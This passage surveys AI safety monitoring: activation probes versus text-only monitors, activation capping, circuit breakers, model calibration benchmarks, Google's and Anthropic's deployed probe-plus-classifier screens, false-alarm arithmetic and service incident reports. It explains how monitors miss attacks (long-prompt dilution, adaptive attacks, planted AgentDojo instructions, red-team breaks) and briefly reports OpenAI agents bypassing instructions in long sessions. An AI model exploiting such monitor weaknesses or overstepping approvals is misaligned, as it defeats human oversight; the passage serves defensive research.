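The case for reading activations is strongest if they reveal something that the text doesn't. But Gao points out that a model's activations are a fixed function of its weights and the text it has read, so an ideal reader with the same text and unlimited computing power could predict the model's behaviour at least as well without them. The practical question is how much activations help a real monitor of limited size.

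Oldfield and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell if a model would have given the same answer without a hint about which answer the user wanted. They gave four Qwen and Gemma models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, anecdotes from an online forum and asked them whether the writer was in the wrong. Each prompt also contained a hint, and the researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the answer the user wanted.

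The monitor was a LoRA adapter that switched on after the conversation had ended and could use everything the model had computed. The researchers also trained separate monitors on altered versions of the same conversations. The model processed these versions afresh, so the monitors trained on them could not use its original computations. One version paraphrased the prompt, another kept the wording but packed the conversation into a single message, and a third only added an opening note that this was a replay. The table gives the AUROC of each monitor and of a simple score based on how strongly the model had preferred its answer.

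| What the monitor used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference for the answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same conversation with an added note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original computations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

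The original computations always scored higher than the best altered version, but by at most 0.014. In a separate check, the monitors could tell whether the researchers had added or subtracted a random pattern in the activations, though neither change left a trace in the text. The small advantage therefore isn't due to an inability to read activations.

The advantage was often larger when paraphrasing the prompt changed the answer the model gave without a hint. In these cases, the strength of the model's preference was a much weaker guide, and its AUROC fell by as much as 0.275. Access to the original run may therefore matter most when the model's behaviour depends on the prompt's exact wording.

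In all these comparisons, the same model processed the altered text, so its habits and knowledge were still available to the monitor. The experiment doesn't show how well a different model would do from the text alone. Oldfield and colleagues cite other recent studies in which predictors with access to activations had no consistent advantage over text-only ones. Their own test covers short answers with two options, and the results may differ for a long task in which an agent hides its intentions. Even if activations add no information beyond the text, a linear probe remains useful because it takes very little compute to run.

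Attackers who know how a monitor works can often evade it. Kramár and colleagues report that their improved probes didn't significantly reduce the success of these adaptive attacks.

### Changing the activations directly

A system can also correct a monitored quantity during generation instead of raising an alarm. Activation capping, a method from 2026, does this along an "assistant" direction, which measures how assistant-like the model's internal state is at each token. Developers can find such a direction by averaging the model's activations while it acts as its usual assistant and subtracting the average while it plays other characters. If a token's activations fall below a set floor along this direction, the software raises them to the floor and leaves everything else unchanged.

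Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and a token has activations (1, −0.5). Its position along the direction is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the floor is 0.7, the software adds 0.5 times the direction, which gives activations of (1.3, −0.1) and a position of 0.7. Tokens already above the floor don't change, so the method interferes less than adding a fixed amount to every token would.

A floor set so that 5% of normal tokens fall below it will alter those tokens, including some in harmless fiction or role-play that a user asked for. A lower floor interferes less with such requests but permits more drift. The method can't stop harmful answers that the model gives while its state is fully assistant-like, such as a confident error about a medicine.

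Circuit breakers, which date from 2024, train the intervention into the model. The developer collects harmful responses and trains the model so that its activations on them no longer resemble those of the original model. A second part of the training penalises any change in the activations on ordinary text, to preserve the model's abilities. When the trained model begins to write something harmful, its activations move away from the states that would let it continue, and the text may break off or become incoherent, which is the intended result.

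Like probes, circuit breakers need examples of harm, so they may miss kinds of harm that the examples don't cover. They also have no threshold that an operator can adjust after training. If the training affects some harmless requests, such as a chemistry student's question about toxic gases, the developer has to retrain the model. With activation capping, the developer only has to lower the floor.

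## Measurements of confidence in released models

Tests of released models measure overconfidence in the systems people use, but they can't identify which training step caused it, because several steps usually separate any two released versions. Chat models are much worse calibrated than their base models, and even leading models' stated confidence is far too high on very hard questions. Newer models are more accurate and do better on tests that penalize wrong answers, but much of the apparent improvement in their calibration may come from higher accuracy alone.

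### Base models and their chat versions

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described the base model as well calibrated and the version trained further for chat as less so. Later comparisons found the same pattern in open models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had trained further to respond to requests. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

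The researchers first used the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's confidence in the four options. The tuned models, in their usual chat format, averaged 72.9% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for the base models. Their average ECE was 0.22, compared with 0.06 for the base models. In all six pairs, the tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than the base model.

About five-sixths of the increase in ECE came from the training rather than the chat format, which adds markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. When the researchers gave the tuned models the same questions as plain text, the average ECE was still 0.19.

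The training has several steps, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute overconfidence to different parts of it, including synthetic training data, reward models that favour confident responses whether or not they are right, and preference training that leads a model to ignore correct alternatives. Separating these causes requires experiments that change one step at a time, like those on RLVR, rather than a comparison of a model's first and last versions.

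### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models directly how likely an answer was to be right, in three ways:

- **P(True):** The model judges whether the answer is correct, and the probability of the word "true" is its confidence.
- **Percentage:** The model states a number from 0 to 100.
- **Label:** The model picks one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which the researchers spaced evenly between 0 and 1.

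The researchers asked each model about all four options for each question, including those the model would not have chosen. The option appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. The table shows averages over the six tuned models, with the base models for comparison.

| Way of asking | Extra confidence in "own" answer | ECE, own answer | ECE, user's answer (estimated) | ECE, base models |
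|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Percentage | 18.1 points | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Label | 26.8 points | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

(The estimates subtract the average improvement from the chat models' ECE in a separate experiment, on the assumption that it presented answers as the model's own.)

The study's headline figure of up to 26% more confidence is an average in percentage points. The largest gap for a single model was 46 points, for Qwen3 30B with labels. Larger models weren't consistently less biased. Within the three families, the larger model had the bigger gap in expected calibration error (ECE) in five of nine comparisons.

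The direction of the bias is surprising because chat models are known for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which should have made them more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models treat an answer in their own turn as one they must already have found likely. In the MMLU test, however, the models hadn't generated these answers. The researchers had placed all four options in the model's turn, and three of the four were wrong. Some of the gap may also come from slight differences in wording. At least for percentages, the question was about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

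The bias also appeared on GSM8K's school math problems, on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and on MMLU questions without the answer options. The average confidence gap ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points, depending on the test and the way of asking. The gap nearly vanished for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B on some GSM8K measures. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model in the study, was 8 to 22 points more confident in its "own" MMLU answers, and its ECE was 0.08 to 0.11 higher.

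The remedy is to copy the model's answer into a user message and ask about it there, which needs an extra request but no retraining. By the estimates in the table, it closes about half of the calibration gap between tuned and base models with P(True) and about four-fifths with percentages. With labels, the tuned models end up better calibrated than the base models. But matching a base model still leaves a tuned model poorly calibrated when the base model's ECE is 0.39. The confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to between 198% and 315% without the remedy and between 135% and 243% with it, depending on the way of asking.

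The remedy might also just lower every estimate, which would reduce the ECE without helping to tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear overall difference between the confidence in right and wrong answers. But the remedy did more than lower every estimate for one group of wrong answers, to which the models assigned up to 60% confidence when the answers were presented as their own and close to zero when they were presented as the user's.

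### Very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*, each model answers and states its confidence, and another model, o3-mini, marks the answer. The leaderboard uses a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. With gaps of 0 and 40 points in two equal groups, the ECE is 20 points and the RMS error is 28.

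When the test came out in early 2025, models had accuracies below 10% and errors above 80 points. The table shows later results from three developers. Each result is dated by the version of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* that copied it from the leaderboard, in August 2025, February 2026 or May 2026. The last column is the sum of the accuracy and the error, which is the highest average confidence the model could have stated.

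| Model | Date | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Maximum average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 11.5% | 71 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 21.6% | 72 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 25.3% | 50 | 75% |
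| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 82% |

Accuracy and calibration improved together, but the models may not have become better at judging their answers. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 80 points when it is right 10% of the time and 50 points when it is right 40% of the time. Ma and colleagues warn that the same thing can happen during training. From Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.7, accuracy rose by 25 points and the error fell by 24, about as expected if the stated confidence had hardly changed. For Gemini and GPT, the error fell by less than accuracy rose.

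Better calibration is possible at the same accuracy. In late 2026, one model on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, with almost the same accuracy, had an error of 51. The most accurate model, at 54.8%, had an error of 39. In August 2025, the lowest error on the leaderboard was 34, for a model that was right only 20% of the time. By late 2026, only the model with an error of 20 had beaten that.

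The test probably overstates how overconfident models are in ordinary use. A question was accepted only if several leading models of the time got it wrong, which favours questions that mislead models. This selection affects those models most, so newer ones may look better calibrated partly because the questions were not screened against them. Mistakes in the answer key also make a model look overconfident when it is right. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. Those subjects make up about 18% of the test, so these mistakes would affect at most about 5% of all questions, too few to explain calibration errors of 40 or 50 points.

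Models can also be overconfident on questions that weren't chosen to defeat them. On AMC mathematics problems, every model that Ma and colleagues tested had an ECE above 0.3.

### Tests that penalize wrong answers

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that takes this into account, and suggests that the usual accuracy grading, which rewards guessing, has contributed to unreliable answers. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Under this rule, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

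When the test appeared in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero. A program that always abstained would have done at least as well as the other 36. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, noted that among the early leaders, Anthropic's models were less likely to give a wrong answer when they couldn't give a correct one, whereas OpenAI's and xAI's ranked high mainly because they were more accurate.

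Artificial Analysis has since published a revised version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The table breaks down the scores of some leading models. Several of the percentages are approximate because they are derived from the published score and either the accuracy or the hallucination rate.

| Model | Date | Version | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial |
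|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1 | 13 | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 1 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October 2026 | 1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 1.1 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 36% |

On the original version, the best score rose from 13 to 44 in about ten months, with GPT-6 Astra just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at the end. Some of the gain came from greater knowledge and some from less guessing. In the April results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy but scored 13 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't among the three most accurate entries, so it was right on at most about 56% of questions, and its score of 33 means it was wrong on at most about 23%. Its predecessor was wrong on about 41%, so nearly all of Gemini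 3.1 Pro's improvement came from fewer wrong answers.

The ranking of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable answers more questions correctly, but Carbon abstains on many of the questions it would get wrong. Fable would lead by nine points with no penalty, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, which suits a user who wants at least 75% confidence, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

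The hallucination rate is easier to misread. Artificial Analysis defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that aren't fully right. Fable's rate on the revised test is therefore about 69%, although only 22% of its responses are wrong. A model can also get a low rate by refusing almost everything. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. On the revised test, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but it wasn't among the top three by net score. Its accuracy must have been below about 49%, well short of Carbon's.

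### How the measure changes the result

Models can rank differently on calibration depending on how their confidence is obtained. Among Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' six tuned models, Qwen3 30B had the second-lowest ECE with P(True), at 0.19, and the highest with labels, at 0.57. Llama 3.1 8B had the fourth-lowest with P(True) and the lowest with labels. The label results also depend on the numbers the researchers assigned to each label. They set "high" to 0.83 without telling the models, so a model that describes its confidence as "high" and is right 70% of the time counts as overconfident by 13 points.

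Measuring confidence by agreement between samples can also reverse a ranking. Suppose two models are both right 70% of the time. Model A gives its most common answer in 70% of samples but always writes "95%" as its confidence. Model B gives the same answer in every sample but writes "75%". By agreement, A's confidence matches its accuracy and B's is 30 points too high. By written confidence, A's is 25 points too high and B's is only 5 points too high. Confidence calculated from token probabilities can depend on the length of the answer. One common version, which Ma and colleagues describe, multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so a 100-token answer with a probability of 99% at every token has a confidence of only 37%.

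The ECE also depends on which answers the researchers include. If a model gives its chosen option 90%, splits the rest equally among the other three, and is right 70% of the time, its ECE over the chosen options alone is 0.20. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include all four options because they also want to know whether confidence is low for wrong answers. Each of the other three has a confidence of 3.3% and is right 10% of the time, so the ECE over all four is 0.10. The ECEs for written percentages are so high because the researchers ask about each option separately, so the confidences don't have to add up to 100%. A model that gives every option 100% has an ECE of 0.75, since only one option in four is right.

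Grouping answers by confidence can hide calibration errors or create false ones. Suppose half of a model's answers have a confidence of 62% and are right 52% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 68% and are right 78% of the time. With groups ten points wide, all the answers fall in the 60–70% group, where average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the ECE is zero. With groups five points wide, the ECE is 0.10. Very small groups can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives every answer a confidence of 50% and each group contains only two answers, on average a quarter of the groups will contain two right answers and a quarter will contain two wrong ones. The expected ECE is then 0.25.

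The Brier score is computed without groups, but it improves with accuracy as well as calibration. In the test with letter probabilities, the base version of Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.10, and the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.07. Gemma still had the better Brier score, 0.14 against 0.17, and it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 63% for Llama.

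## Monitors in service and incident reports

Google and Anthropic both use probes to screen traffic to their commercial models. In both designs, a lightweight probe checks all traffic and passes doubtful cases to a larger classifier. The companies report that these systems have low error rates and use very little compute, but almost nobody outside the companies has published measurements. Operators have also described failures in service, and in several cases users or outsiders noticed the problem before the operator identified it.

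### Google's probes and long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on a user's prompt and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but a user can submit up to about a million tokens, such as a one-line request together with several software projects. On long prompts, a linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 99% of the cyberattack requests, and an attention probe missed 88%.

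The attention probe fails because the weights it gives to tokens must add up to 1 over the whole prompt. Suppose ten harmful tokens each count 148 times as much as an ordinary token. In a 100-token prompt they hold 94% of the total weight. In a 900,000-token prompt they hold 0.16%, so they barely affect the score.

The redesigned probe computes the weighted average separately within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so text elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a harmful passage. The table compares it with other monitors. The last column is a weighted average over nine test sets, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

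| Monitor | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| Redesigned probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
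| Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

A monitor that scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token is more likely to raise a false alarm on a long prompt, which has more stray tokens that could score high. One such monitor caught every long attack but flagged 82% of long ordinary prompts. Training on long prompts solved the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold.

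Kramár and colleagues then paired the redesigned probe with a language model. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini decides the cases in between. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Even a much cheaper setting, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything, had a lower error than Flash. The uncertainty ranges of most settings overlap, though, so the exact ranking isn't reliable. (Kramár and colleagues also write that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tested, but their results put Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly ahead of it.)

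Google used these findings for probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. The error rates above come from the researchers' own test sets, not from live traffic. The probes read only the prompt, so they can't respond to harm that first appears in the answer.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check prompts and responses for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first generation used separate classifiers for prompts and responses, and missed some attacks that were recognizable only when the two were read together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.38%.

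Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the replacement, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. A linear probe scores every token from the model's activations as the model writes, and the system keeps a running average.
2. If the average passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the response so far.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

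A probe that judges a response while the model is still writing it is harder to train, because each label covers the whole exchange. If a harmless opening leads to a harmful answer in half the examples, ordinary training pushes the probe towards 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe's score is highest. A token with a score of 4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

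On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, and the two together did better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose how to weight the two scores using the same test data, which slightly inflates the combined result, though equal weights did nearly as well. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

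The next table compares four designs. A serious break is an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
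| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The live-traffic figures in the last row come from a month-long trial in December 2025, in which the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Anthropic estimates the added computing at about 1%. That is consistent with the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from 0.38%. But the older design in the table had a rate of only 0.073%, so the drop from that design is about a third, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. The announcement also presents 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues count every refused query, including any that were harmful.

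The evidence on attacks is also weaker than the rates suggest. Paid testers found one serious break in 198,000 attempts on the final system and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. If the two were equally easy to break, the final system would still do this well in about 15% of such comparisons. The paid testers found four attacks that worked on all eight questions against the older design, and none against the final system. They also found no such attacks on the design that pairs a small classifier with a larger one, but expert testers outside the paid programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

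All these figures are the companies' own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR, a peer-reviewed conference, and *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, noted that Google and Anthropic had independently arrived at very similar designs. But reviewers and commentators don't repeat the measurements. Government institutes in the UK and the US and the research group FAR.AI tested versions of Anthropic's system, but the rates in the table come from Anthropic's programme. In earlier work on low-compute monitors, Anthropic advised against taking its performance figures at face value until the monitors had been tested by adaptive attackers.

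### The arithmetic of rare events

Even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms if harmful exchanges are rare enough. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 99% of harmful exchanges and 0.1% of harmless ones. In ten million exchanges, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine.

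| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Catches | Genuine share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 99 | 50% |

Perfect detection would catch only one more case, while halving the false-alarm rate from 0.1% would spare about 5,000 users a false alarm. Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.001% takes about 300,000 harmless exchanges without a single alarm.

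A second stage helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it clears 99% of the 10,000 false alarms and keeps 95% of the genuine ones, about 100 false alarms and 94 genuine alarms remain. If both stages react to the same misleading words, the second will clear far fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which is a reason to pair a probe with a classifier.

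At Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05%, ten million exchanges would lead to 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the exchanges were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be of harmless requests. The real share of harmful requests could be much higher.

Detection rates per exchange also overstate the protection against a persistent attacker. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 99% chance of detection, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An operator can reduce that chance by suspending accounts after repeated alarms, but then false alarms can get honest users suspended.

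### From scores to alarms for agents

A monitor that checks every step an agent takes has many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao calculates that if each of ten harmless attempts at a task has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of harmless tasks will have at least one. If the alarms tend to occur together, the share could be as low as 5%.

Gao therefore sets the threshold on whole tasks:

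1. Collect independent calibration tasks and record the highest score among each task's safe attempts.
2. Sort these scores from highest to lowest.
3. Go as far down the list as possible while still being 95% confident that at most 5% of new tasks will have a safe attempt above the threshold.

With 100 tasks, the threshold is the second-highest score. With fewer than 59, even the highest score is too low a threshold. For 58 tasks, the chance that more than 5% of new ones would exceed it is still 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%. One of Gao's tests, on agents operating a business website, had only 23 suitable tasks, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms, although its AUROC was 0.87.

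A second test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker has planted instructions in the material an agent reads. The monitors read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it read the planted text and predicted whether it would follow the instructions. Each case was run ten times. A monitor that averaged the activations had an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts, but with false alarms capped at 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Gao's main monitor, which used the last token's activations, caught two.

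A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no bad attempts. If every bad attempt scores 0.8, and 92% of good attempts score lower while 8% score higher, the AUROC is 0.92. Any threshold that flags at most 5% of good attempts must then be above 0.8, so the monitor misses every bad attempt.

With a 10% false-alarm budget, the main monitor caught 20 of the 38 cases but raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases (18.7%). Gao calculates that an overshoot this large would have about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the test cases resembled the calibration cases, so the two sets probably differed. Both came from the same benchmark, and live traffic could differ more.

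Choosing the monitor with the best AUROC can make alarms worse. In a test on predicting refusals, Gao retrained a monitor to do well at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% of refusals, up from 78%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao retrained it after seeing the test results, and the same approach failed at the 5% budget.

The AgentDojo test is small, and it fell two cases short of the 40 that Gao required in advance. Counting ten attempts as one case is also stricter than most services need, because they usually run a task once.

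### When the model changes

A probe depends on how one version of a model represents information, and developers often alter models after release. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models to detect harmful requests, high stakes, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and tested the old probes again.

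Some updates quantized the model, which stores its numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and others fine-tuned it with LoRA adapters. The table covers 2,520 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapters | −0.037 to −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
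| LoRA on a quantized model | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information degraded most, with AUROC falling by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. A small drop in AUROC could also come with a larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the share caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 10 percentage points.

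An update usually preserves the information a probe relies on but moves it to a different direction in the model's activations. Suppose a probe has weights (1, 0), and harmful requests have activations (2, 0) while harmless ones have (0, 0). If fine-tuning moves the harmful ones to (0, 2), the old probe scores both groups zero, although they are as far apart as before. In a sample of 42 cases, probes retrained after the update recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance.

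Duan also found a repair that needs no labelled examples. The developer runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a formula that converts the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, since a case counted as repaired if it regained half the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the personal-information probes typically recovered almost completely.

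The evidence covers only modest updates to models with two and seven billion parameters, so the repair may not work between two separately trained generations of a model. Duan recommends rechecking monitors after any fine-tuning. A second-stage classifier that reads only text doesn't have this weakness, which is another reason to combine it with a probe.

### What incident reports leave out

Accounts of failures in service come mostly from operators, who choose what to publish. If a limit or monitor prevents a failure, there is usually no incident to report, so these accounts can't show how often such techniques work. They also overrepresent failures that outsiders can see. Users quickly notice nonsense but may miss a confident wrong answer because it can look like any other answer.

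### ChatGPT's incoherent replies, February 2024

On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began producing nonexistent words and incomplete sentences, according to Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024). Gizmodo reported that users posted screenshots. OpenAI began investigating in response to reports.

OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an optimization that made some GPU configurations return incorrect results. The software picked slightly wrong numbers for tokens, and the resulting word sequences made no sense. Seven minutes after opening the investigation, OpenAI announced that it had identified the problem, and about seven and a half hours after opening it, reported normal service.

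OpenAI didn't publish the probabilities or activations behind these replies, so outsiders can only infer whether another safeguard would have caught the fault. An entropy limit in training couldn't have prevented it, because the fault was in the software that ran the model. Nucleus sampling removes unlikely tokens before the final choice, so it can't correct an error in that choice.

A check on token probabilities might have caught the fault. Over a long text, the average surprise of the chosen tokens should be close to the average entropy of the distributions they came from. If the entropy averages 0.5 nats and the surprise averages 6 nats, the software is probably choosing tokens incorrectly. If the fault had also corrupted the probabilities, a copy of the model on unaffected hardware would have had to rescore the text. A probe for harmful requests would not be expected to react to this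 fault, but an anomaly detector might have reacted once nonsense filled the conversation.

### Three faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's responses worse.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on August 5 and affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on August 29 made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. The fault would not necessarily cause unusual entropy or low confidence, so a record of which server handled each request would be a more direct check.

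The second fault began on August 25, when a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very rare. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Confidence measures based on token probabilities would have missed these errors, and nucleus sampling would have kept the wrong tokens, because the fault had made those tokens likely.

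Comparing the model's token probabilities for the same text on two kinds of hardware would have revealed the second fault. If the correct probability of a token is one in a million and the faulty software gives it 50%, while the other tokens keep their proportions, the KL divergence at that position is about 6.2 nats. Between two correct implementations, it should be close to zero. Anthropic added a simpler test, which looks for unexpected characters before new software goes into service.

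The third fault was in the code that selects tokens. Claude uses nucleus sampling to avoid nonsense, which requires the software to find the most likely tokens quickly across several chips. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate search for the top tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models.

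This failure occurred in a safeguard against incoherent text. If the right token has 90% of the probability and the software drops it, a token that had 6% is chosen 60% of the time, because it holds 6 of the remaining 10 percentage points. An entropy floor would not have prevented this. The software could directly check that the most likely token is always among the candidates. Anthropic switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of speed.

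Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from normal variation. It opened an investigation only after complaints increased in late August. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic's status log *Model output quality* (2025) shows that fixes for the known causes were in place by September 12. The company has since promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the systems that serve users.

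### Long-running agents, July and August 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model. The existing approval system judged actions one at a time. According to OpenAI, each step in one incident could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

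OpenAI added a monitor that covers whole sessions and, according to IT Brief New Zealand, can pause one if the model appears to be bypassing an instruction or a safety boundary. It also changed the model's training, because the model remembered instructions less reliably in long sessions. OpenAI built new tests from the observed failures and, by its own assessment, improving results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

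Gao's arithmetic applies to session monitors too. If a monitor checks each step of a 500-step session and has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it will interrupt 39% of harmless sessions. To avoid this, a developer has to set the threshold using complete harmless sessions.

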